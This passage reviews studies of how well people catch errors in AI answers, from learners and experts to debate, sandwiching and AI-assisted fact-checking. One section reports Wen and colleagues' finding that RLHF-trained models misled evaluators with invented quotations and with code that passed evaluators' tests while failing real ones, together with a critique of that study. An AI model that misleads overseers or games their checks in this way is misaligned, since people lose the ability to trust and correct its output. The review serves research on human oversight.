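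Learners who are new to a subject catch far fewer errors. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), 177 people studied introductory statistics with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make specific factual errors. The learners had a textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus by reporting problems with a button under each response. They had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

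| Study | Who judged | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | 92% | 21% |
| Kabir and colleagues | 12 programmers | 61% | not reported |
| Li and colleagues | 177 statistics learners | about 15% | not reported |
| Shekar and colleagues | 96 lay adults | 13% | 5% |

People with relevant training have the two highest scores in the table, but the tasks also differed. The engineering students had to judge each solution. The statistics learners were doing another task, and had to notice an error without a prompt and then decide to report it. Some may have noticed errors and not pressed the button. These four studies cannot show how much higher the statistics learners' rate would have been if they had known more statistics.

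*When LLMs Hallucinate* used a randomised design to study how learners react to errors in AI feedback. Its 252 participants solved 12 maths problems and received feedback that was wrong in none, half or all cases, or no feedback at all. The researchers measured how useful and how accurate participants thought the feedback was. Only perceived accuracy bears on detection, because learners can find feedback unhelpful without recognising that it is wrong.

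### How large the knowledge gap can be

Rein and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in knowledge directly with *GPQA*, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Equally qualified people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

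After the same correction for guessing as for the crowd workers' 35%, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. Under the simple model from the first section, each group's hit rate for an AI's answers could exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the same number of percentage points.

Real judgements could fall on either side of these limits, because answering a question and judging an AI's answer are different tasks. Judging can be easier. A chemist who is sure that option A is impossible, but can't choose between B, C and D, would answer correctly only a third of the time, yet would reject A whenever an AI proposed it. The AI's explanation may also contain a visible mistake. But judging can be harder, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer can persuade people to abandon the right one they would have given unaided. Participants in the film experiments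 gave up many right answers after seeing the AI's answers, although they were not specialists.

AI models have since scored higher than the specialists on GPQA. A specialist who disagrees with a current model on this kind of question may therefore be wrong, so researchers who study specialists need to count false alarms as carefully as hits.

### What experts overlook

Experts can miss errors in AI text even when the text is about their own work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each expert chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them, which an AI system answered using passages it retrieved from the papers. In a two-hour session, the experts first read the answers and commented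 on any shortcomings, then reviewed them again with a 34-question checklist based on error types the researchers had identified earlier.

Without the checklist, all ten experts noticed cases where the AI had misunderstood a paper, and eight noticed wrong details. Six mentioned hallucinations in general, but only one to three mentioned any given type, such as invented numbers or non-existent page numbers. The difference between answers with and without the checklist was greatest for citations, in which the system had sometimes made up authors, titles or journals. The paper's table shows that one expert noticed this problem without the checklist and eight with it, though the text names only five of the eight. One expert had noticed a faulty citation by chance because it got the expert's own name wrong.

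The checklist contained no facts about the papers, so the experts must have already known what they needed to recognise these errors or been able to find it in the papers, which they consulted during the session. The checklist prompted them to check. In the Moses experiments, people also failed to use knowledge available to them, but they had the relevant fact in memory. Few researchers remember the page numbers of every paper they cite, so the experts missed some of the citation errors because they skipped a check, not because they ignored something they remembered.

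The checklist may not fully explain the additional errors the experts found, because they were reading the answers for a second time and no comparison group reread them without the checklist. The low counts for specific hallucinations may also overstate how many the experts missed. An expert who called an invented figure wrong had caught the error, even without realising that the AI had invented the figure, and the researchers could have recorded the comment under wrong details. This objection applies less to citations, since only one of the ten experts set out to check them.

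The counts also show how many experts mentioned each type of error, not what share of the errors the experts caught. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that the researchers chose partly because they could run it on their own machines. They caution that their findings may not fully apply to more powerful models.

While developing the checklist, Martin-Boyle and colleagues also compared experts with a non-expert. Two scientists commented on 68 answers about their own papers. They and an AI developer then sorted the errors in these comments into types. Of the 49 types, 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. In one case, an answer about tests of a microphone array left out the most important early test. The developer recorded missing information, while the scientist also recognised that the answer got the order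 of the tests wrong. The developer was working from the scientists' comments, so the comparison does not show what a non-expert would have noticed alone, but it does suggest that people with different backgrounds understand the same error differently.

### What expertise brings besides facts

Experts and novices may use the same rule for deciding what to check and get very different results. Some of the statistics learners checked the chatbot only when it contradicted something they already believed. This works well for a statistician, who will notice most contradictions, but a beginner has few relevant beliefs and may see no reason to check anything. Other learners assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Both habits leave novices with unchecked errors even when they have a textbook to consult.

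Experts also have better ways to check. All 12 programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues ran code to test at least part of a solution, and seven searched for unfamiliar terms or read the documentation. Someone who can't program could have the same software and time but not know what to test. So part of an expert's advantage in such a study comes from knowing how to check, which a test of factual knowledge alone would not measure.

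Experts and non-experts may also differ in motivation. The NASA researchers were reading claims about their own papers and had an obvious interest in whether the claims were correct. The lay readers in the medical experiment had to imagine being patients with someone else's complaint. Comparing two such groups would partly measure differences in how much they cared. Testing each person both inside and outside their own field would help separate knowledge from general carefulness, though people may still care more about their own field.

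Experts in a subject may not know what mistakes AI systems tend to make. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that their experts overlooked citations partly because they did not know that language models often invent them, and partly because checking them takes time. Experience with chatbots might help, but the evidence is mixed. Statistics learners with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, whereas engineering students who used AI more often were less accurate at judging solutions (a correlation of −0.36). Frequent users may have learned what errors look like or got used to accepting answers. The engineering result is weak evidence, though, because each student made only four judgements, most of them correct, and heavy users may have known less physics.

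People can detect some errors without much subject knowledge. In a follow-up experiment in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), learners detected more errors involving faulty logic when the chatbot gave shorter answers, though they did not consult other sources more often. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, and so gave learners no help in telling which answers were wrong, made them less likely to adopt its wrong answers but had mixed effects on how much they learned.

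### Errors people remember noticing

Another way to study detection is to ask people which AI errors they have come across. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 68% of users said they had encountered false output, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One participant wrote that they hadn't noticed any hallucinations but couldn't rule out having been affected. The same caution applies to the other groups. Someone who has never noticed an error may have used AI only for safe tasks, or may have believed every false statement it made.

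The number of errors a person reports in a survey depends on how many they encountered, noticed and remembered. Suppose one person encounters 20 errors and notices two, while another encounters four and notices three. The second person will probably report more errors, although the first missed 18 and the second missed only one. A group that reports many errors may therefore be good at noticing them or may just use AI more often, and surveys can't show which.

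The same problem affects which errors people report. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students to describe hallucinations they had observed. Incorrect or non-existent sources were the largest category, making up nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems. The NASA experts rarely noticed faulty citations on their own. A student who tries to open a non-existent paper learns immediately that it doesn't exist, but someone who only reads the reference may never find out. The survey therefore shows which errors students notice, and these may not be the most common ones.

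Students' accounts of how they spot hallucinations have the same limitation. About half of the comments described judging the answer directly, often by noticing that it seemed illogical or unexpected, and 46% described some form of checking. Of the comments about checking, 30% described going back to the same model, for example to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. These methods may have worked on the errors the students remember, but nobody knows how often they missed others. To find out, researchers would need to collect people's conversations with chatbots and have someone else look for the errors, as the physicists did with the students' ChatGPT answers.

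## Giving or withholding the source text

Comparing experts with non-experts cannot isolate the effect of knowledge, so some researchers control what participants know. They ask about a passage that participants have never read, such as a little-known short story, and decide who may read it and for how long. Until they read it, a chemist and a historian know equally little about how the story ends.

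Several of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Readers with no time limit determined the correct answers.

### Three minutes with the passage

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, let people see the passage but limited their time. They were studying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers then adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. This training might teach a model to give correct answers or only ones that look correct.

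In the reading task, Llama-2-7B, a small model now several generations old, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for it. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The 35 evaluators came from the freelance site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a given problem, and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

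Wen and colleagues tried two rewards for the reading task. A task-specific reward was modeled on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and a general one was modeled on the preferences of people comparing chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

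| | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF | Mistaken verdicts overall, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues call the acceptance of a wrong output a "false positive", which is a miss in the terms used here. After training, the hit rate fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward, from 53% to 30% with the general one, and from 70% to 52% for programs. They calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in misses can't be due to the trained model failing on different questions.

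It could still reflect a general increase in trust, and the paper's other figures help to test this. Approval of the outputs rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 for programs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. If that share had stayed exactly the same, the increase in wrong outputs accepted would be half the sum of the rises in approval and in mistaken verdicts. The increase in right outputs rejected would be half the difference, subtracting the rise in approval from the rise in mistaken verdicts. On that assumption, wrong outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs, rose by 10.8 points with the task-specific reward, 8.4 with the general reward and 14.4 for programs. Right outputs rejected rose by 4.8 points with the task-specific reward, fell by 1.0 with the general reward and barely changed for programs. Greater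 trust alone would have made evaluators reject clearly fewer right outputs, so their sensitivity must have fallen.

The evaluators' explanations suggest why. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other or included irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One response supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with a made-up quotation full of statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

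After RLHF, the programs became harder to read and better at passing the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure made its error easy to find. The program from after RLHF passed only 26.8% of those tests, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

### Did the time limit cause the failures?

Most adults would need about 15 minutes to read a QuALITY passage. Evaluators had three minutes, so they often can't have known the relevant facts, even though they had access to them. Their misses may therefore reflect the time limit more than their ability to detect errors.

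The comparison before and after RLHF partly answers this objection. The time limit was the same for both, so the deadline by itself does not explain why evaluators missed more errors after RLHF. Less effort does not explain it either, because the reading evaluators used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from after RLHF (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

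The misses were spread across most evaluators, not confined to a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues hired 45 reading evaluators and kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially if they agreed blindly with the model. Error rates rose for 71% of the remaining evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one, and for nine of the ten programmers.

Lack of time also doesn't explain why evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. With two possible answers, people who know nothing about a passage and ignore the argument should be right about half the time, so the arguments must have led some evaluators to the wrong answer.

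But this might not have happened without the deadline. An evaluator with an hour could look up every quotation in the passage and find an invented one, however plausible it sounded. RLHF may have made errors more convincing only to people who couldn't check them. The experiment couldn't test this because it had no group with more time. We also can't tell from the time records whether the trained model's arguments took longer to check, because the reading evaluators always ran out of time.

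### A problem with the training

Another criticism is that the models were trained for the reading task without most of each story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report finding this in the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model received none of the story, so it could not tell right answers from wrong ones and could only reward the model being trained for arguments that sounded good. That model received only the opening of each passage, which GPT-4o estimated was too little to settle the answer in 86 to 88% of cases.

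Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, this time giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing. The missing text therefore explains much of the original model's failure to improve. In the programming task, the training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training with full descriptions.

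Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing text was part of the design, since human evaluators often can't check long documents either. But their paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard practice. The critique seriously weakens the paper's claim that standard RLHF makes models more misleading.

The human results are less affected. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. The experiment still shows that the hit rate for the same questions, under the same time limit, can fall by 24 percentage points when the model's arguments for its wrong answers change. It does not show how convincing a properly trained model's remaining errors would be.

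### Judges who never see the passage

Other researchers have withheld the passage altogether. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story that they could not read. In some sessions, two people who had the story argued for opposite answers. In "consultancy" sessions, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debaters and advisers could quote short extracts, and software marked the genuine quotations. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and debaters.

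Judges estimated how likely each answer was to be correct before they heard any arguments. In 91% of debates, they gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance. These estimates serve as a knowledge check on each item and show that the judges started with almost no relevant knowledge.

Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 was the debater or adviser, they were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing an adviser, with no detectable difference between the two. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges caught GPT-4 87% of the time but humans only 60%. Judges also rejected GPT-4's advice in 26% of the cases where it was right, so some of their success at catching it came from general doubt.

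*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The judges were 21 people who had passed a training and selection phase. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser, and 60% with only the question and the two answers.

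| Who argued | No arguments | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In earlier research, people who could read the passage without a time limit scored 89% on the harder QuALITY questions. Khan and colleagues expect such readers to do somewhat better on the questions in their study, which exclude any that one of those readers got wrong. Even so, judges given a debate did almost as well as people who had read the story.

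Khan and colleagues cite two 2022 papers in which Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions.

The judges with no passage also did much better than the evaluators who had the passage for three minutes. Before RLHF, those evaluators were right 57 to 59% of the time, compared with 74 to 80% for judges with a single adviser. In both designs, the AI or adviser was wrong about half the time. The studies differ too much for a precise comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that the judges knew which quotations were genuine. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations in a test with AI judges, accuracy fell. If nobody checks the quotations, a debater could invent a different story. A few verified sentences may therefore help a reader more than a whole document they have no time to search.

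### What the judges' mistakes were

The judges knew nothing about the story beforehand, so researchers can trace what each one learned from the transcript. Michael and colleagues did this for judges' wrong verdicts with human debaters and advisers, and labelled each mistake with one or more causes.

Judges with a single adviser made mistakes mainly because they lacked information. In 52% of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Inattention mattered more in debates, where 38% of mistakes involved a judge who had not taken in a clear argument from the honest debater. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater had left out important evidence or used it badly.

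These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each setting, and they depend on how the researchers interpreted the transcripts. But few other studies in this field separate people who lacked a fact from people who had just been shown it and didn't use it.

Time pressure may explain some of the inattention. Judges lost a little of their score for each extra round, and in a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's claims. But a longer discussion might not have helped much. Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read a transcript.

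### Sandwiching

Michael and colleagues describe their experiment as a variant of "sandwiching", a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues carried out in 2022. The name refers to the AI model's place between non-expert participants, who are less capable at the task, and experts, who are more reliable. The participants work with the model to produce the best answers they can, and the experts then score those answers. For example, people without medical training might use a chatbot to answer medical questions, and physicians would mark their answers.

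Researchers developed the design to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. If non-experts can get expert-level answers from an unreliable model, the same method might work when no human expert is available to check them. In the debate experiments, the people with the story stand in for the more capable AI, and the readers with no time limit supply the expert verdict.

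Sandwiching gives researchers a gold label that does not depend on the participants' knowledge. But the score is for the final answer, which a participant can get right without detecting anything, by following a model that happens to be correct. To measure detection, researchers would have to calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate from how participants treated the model's first answers.

### The whole article, three passages or an explanation

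Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared several levels of access to the source in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, the study of AI extractions mentioned in the first section. Its 162 participants, all in the United States, each judged 15 answers about three articles on endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the full article, the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant to the answer, or only a language model's explanation.

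The AI's real answers were all correct, so the researchers also told it to produce "plausible but incorrect answers", which made up about 30% of what participants saw.

Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the three paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences were not statistically significant. Participants accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the answers respectively. If exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong, these figures imply the following rates:

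| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Response bias, c | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |
| Average time for a correct verdict | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

Irons and colleagues conclude that the explanations led people to rely too much on the AI and miss its errors. People with an explanation did catch about half as many errors as the others, but their sensitivity (d′) was nearly the same, so the explanations mainly made them more inclined to believe the answers. These are rough estimates from group averages, and the explanation group's d′ is especially uncertain because it depends on a very low false-alarm rate.

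That group's sensitivity may also be a poor measure of the participants' own ability to detect errors. The researchers had asked the language model to justify every answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, and they left those explanations in. They also told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants, who had little else to judge by without the article, could therefore have caught errors just by agreeing with the explanation.

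The results for the full article are more informative about people. These participants had all the relevant facts and no strict time limit, yet they missed about a quarter of the errors. The researchers had excluded responses where people did not open the article, so failing to look at it does not explain the misses. Participants may have stopped searching too soon or misread what they found. They earned a flat hourly rate and had no stake in the answers, so their patience may have limited them as a deadline limited Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

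In an exploratory analysis, access to the full article mattered most for complicated answers. Accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple details such as a location. For lists and summaries, people given the full article were more accurate than people given an explanation. People given three paragraphs tended to reject these answers more often, perhaps because the paragraphs did not cover everything in the answers.

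### A missing text and missing training

When a study hides a story from participants, one good quotation can tell them what they need to know. If the question is whether a character is a robot, a sentence describing the character's human childhood may settle it, and any adult can understand that sentence. But a lay reader who sees the right paragraph of a pharmacology textbook may not understand it, or may not realise that it applies only to children. On the GPQA questions described earlier, highly educated people from other fields answered only about a third correctly even though they could search the web, because they lacked the training to use what they found.

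Michael et al. and Khan et al. both acknowledge this limit. Their judges lacked information but could reason as well as the debaters, or nearly as well. Khan et al. add that a model may know things it can't back up with a quotation. Similarly, a specialist's sense that a result looks too good comes from many cases, not from one document.

People without training also bring their own beliefs, whereas the judges of the science fiction stories had none about the plot. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19, on which most adults already have opinions. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9% went from a correct verdict to a wrong one after hearing a single AI adviser, while 40.5% stayed correct. After a debate, 8.6% switched to a wrong verdict and 55.6% stayed correct. So of the judges who started out correct, about 36% ended up wrong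 after hearing a single adviser, compared with about 13% after a debate. Some of the initial verdicts were probably guesses, but the result suggests that a one-sided argument can mislead people who know something about the subject as well as those who know nothing.

Researchers have also begun to use real differences in ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser, and recruited human judges who were not experts in the subjects. The debaters were more capable than the judges but had no hidden text or answer key. This design more closely resembles asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar field, but it loses the control that a hidden passage provides, because judges may already know some of the facts.

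In one way, people may be worse off judging claims about a story they can't read than claims about a subject they haven't studied. Someone who has never studied medicine still knows that a person can't safely take a kilogram of aspirin, but almost anything can happen in a science fiction story. But people who can't read the story know that they are ignorant of it, which should make them cautious. A person with a little knowledge of medicine may not realise how much they don't know, and may feel no need to ask for a quotation.

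## Letting participants search or use AI help

People who use chatbots can usually look things up. Open-book experiments let participants do the same, using a search engine, a set of retrieved passages or a second AI that checks the first. These experiments test whether people can find the relevant fact as well as whether they remember it.

A participant can now get the relevant fact in two ways. Let m be the share of facts that the participant knows from memory, s the chance that they look up a fact they don't know, and f the chance that they find it and understand it. Then

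share of facts available = m + (1 − m) × s × f

A participant who knows 20% of the facts, looks up half of the rest and succeeds in 80% of those searches has 52% of the facts available. Researchers often set some of these percentages, for example by making everyone search. This calculation leaves out people who are sure of something false and therefore don't look it up.

### Search results beside the answer

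In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 560 US adults to three groups, so participants didn't choose whether to search. The control group (191 people) saw only questions and an AI's answers. The "static" group (192) also saw the top three Google results for each question. The "dynamic" group (177) had to run a search themselves, starting from a suggested query that they could change, and upload a screenshot of the results.

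Each participant rated nine answers by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 on a scale from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). As in the group's earlier closed-book study, a third of the answers were genuine, a third contained a minor falsehood and a third a major one.

| Mean accuracy rating | Control | Static search | Dynamic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
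| Minor falsehoods | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major falsehoods | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Static and dynamic search results lowered the ratings of false answers by similar amounts, and neither made people more suspicious of genuine answers. The gap in ratings between genuine answers and minor falsehoods roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 with static results and 0.74 with dynamic ones.

Only the people who ran their own searches rated genuine answers higher than the control group did, and they were also the most confident in those ratings. The static results included a correct answer as often as the results people found themselves, in about 91% of cases. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people distrust an AI when it supplies the evidence for its own answer.

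A correct answer was on the screen about nine times out of ten, so a lack of available facts can't explain most of the remaining misses. Minor falsehoods still got an average rating of about 3.4, on the "accurate" side of the midpoint. Some participants may not have read the results closely enough to notice that a detail differed. Others may have noticed but decided that an answer with one wrong detail was still mostly accurate. A page can also answer the question without mentioning the detail that the AI got wrong. The average rating doesn't show how often each of these happened.

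### Reading passages or reading an explanation

Participants can get the same information much faster if an AI reads the sources for them, but they then rely on it to read them correctly. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off with 80 crowdworkers and GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false. People wrote the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge, so the experiment tested AI help, not the detection of AI-written falsehoods.

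The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another read ten Wikipedia passages per claim, and a third read a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from the same passages. Accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and one minute with an explanation.

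GPT-3.5's explanations reached the right verdict 78% of the time. Splitting the claims by whether it was right shows what the time saving cost:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

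People judged claims less accurately with a wrong explanation than with no help. Showing them the passages as well did not reliably fix this, even though they took as long as people who had only the passages. Seeing arguments for both sides made people less likely to follow GPT-3.5's errors, but also less likely to accept its correct verdicts.

We can estimate what the other participants already knew from the group that saw only the claims. That group scored 59% on true-or-false questions, which suggests that people knew about 18% of the answers and guessed the rest. On the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, they scored 49%, no better than guessing. So the wrong explanations probably replaced guesses more often than knowledge. Participants also often said that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. The estimate is rough because, on claims designed to fool people, some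 participants' misconceptions could have cancelled out others' knowledge in the average score.

People who rejected a wrong explanation often needed no outside knowledge. In about 41% of these cases, they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For instance, GPT-3.5 said that a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried was false, then gave details that supported the claim. A newer model would probably contradict itself less often, so readers would have this cue less often.

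### Sentences from real chatbot answers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In the first round, 475 people from Prolific researched the sentences online and judged whether they were accurate. The participants had passed a general competence filter but were not trained fact-checkers.

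Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of about five or six verdicts per sentence raised this to 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). The researchers' AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 87.7%. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and reasoned to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict from the correctly formatted runs, and measured its confidence by how much those runs agreed.

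The 75.1% is overall accuracy, so it is hard to compare with a hit rate. Participants could also answer that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, and the researchers scored this as wrong. In a study of detection, this scoring would treat someone who admits they couldn't find out the same as someone who confidently believes a falsehood.

People did better than the checker on the 280 sentences where its verdicts were least consistent, with its runs agreeing 62% of the time or less. The majority of participants was right on 71.3% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the checker. When the researchers used human verdicts for these sentences and the checker's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone. They picked the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

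### Why evidence worked better than verdicts

Jain and colleagues then varied which parts of the checker's output participants saw. They tested ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no AI help, while the others saw various combinations of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, or AI-generated arguments for both verdicts. Everyone with AI help read a warning that it could be misleading.

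On the 280 uncertain sentences, the only help that clearly improved accuracy was search results with selected quotations but no reasoning or verdict. People who saw these were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those without AI help (p = 0.023).

The table compares this group with people who also saw the reasoning and verdict. For d′ and c, disagreeing with the checker counts as calling its verdict false, so a positive c means people tended to agree with it. The 45% is estimated from the group's overall accuracy.

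| | No AI help | Search results and quotations | Reasoning and verdict added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 67.3% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| Accuracy when the checker was right | 71% | 79% | 86% |
| Accuracy when the checker was wrong | 62% | 64% | about 45% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tendency to agree, c | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Quotations made people better at judging the sentences. Adding the reasoning and verdict mainly made them agree with the checker more, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

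The checker could find useful sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Participants can draw their own conclusion from the quotations alone, but if they also see an argument for the wrong verdict, they have to find the flaw in it. When the checker was wrong, showing only its verdict did no detectable harm, but showing the verdict with a confidence score did. Search results without the selected quotations made little difference, probably because participants could already search.

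Participants were least accurate, at 64.9%, when they saw arguments for both verdicts, though their accuracy was not significantly lower than with no help. The text was twice as long as in any other version, and some people may have ignored it. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not stop people from following wrong verdicts.

These findings all concern sentences on which the checker was wrong about 40% of the time. Showing its verdicts would do less harm on sentences where it is nearly always right.

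### What practice changed

When Jain and colleagues later went back to the same pool of participants, quotations no longer raised accuracy detectably. People without AI help were now right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the time on the 280 uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Seeing the AI's full output, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

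The researchers attribute the improvement to practice on this task and similar ones. They did not randomly assign people to practise, so some of the improvement could have come from weaker participants leaving. If practice was the main cause, people probably learned how to search, which sources to trust and what the researchers counted as accurate. They can't have learned most of the facts, because the sentences covered whatever users had asked Gemini about and each person judged only a few dozen per round. The original 75.1% would then be a result for people new to fact-checking, and a poor guide to how well they could do with training.

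### A larger study with mixed tasks

Jain also led a larger project, which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. For each item, three people answered without AI help, three with one kind of help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as that group's answer.

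In one method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Group accuracy | No AI help | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
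| Items that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Items that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed. People corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, but their accuracy on items the AI got right rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the three conditions in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. The people who received AI help may therefore have differed from those who didn't. They also identified the AI's errors from answers each model gave separately, which were not always the answers raters saw.

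Most of the items were not questions of fact. Six of the eight datasets asked about other things, such as whether an AI was being deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The pooled fall in corrections is therefore weak evidence about factual errors. The two factual datasets, with 1,527 items between them, had very different results:

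| Group accuracy | No AI help | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| FACTS | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% |

CulturalBench asks people to mark four proposed answers to a question about a culture as true or false, so it tests falsehood detection directly. AI help made little difference on this task. FACTS asks people to find an answer themselves, and their accuracy fell by 27 points when Sonnet suggested candidate answers.

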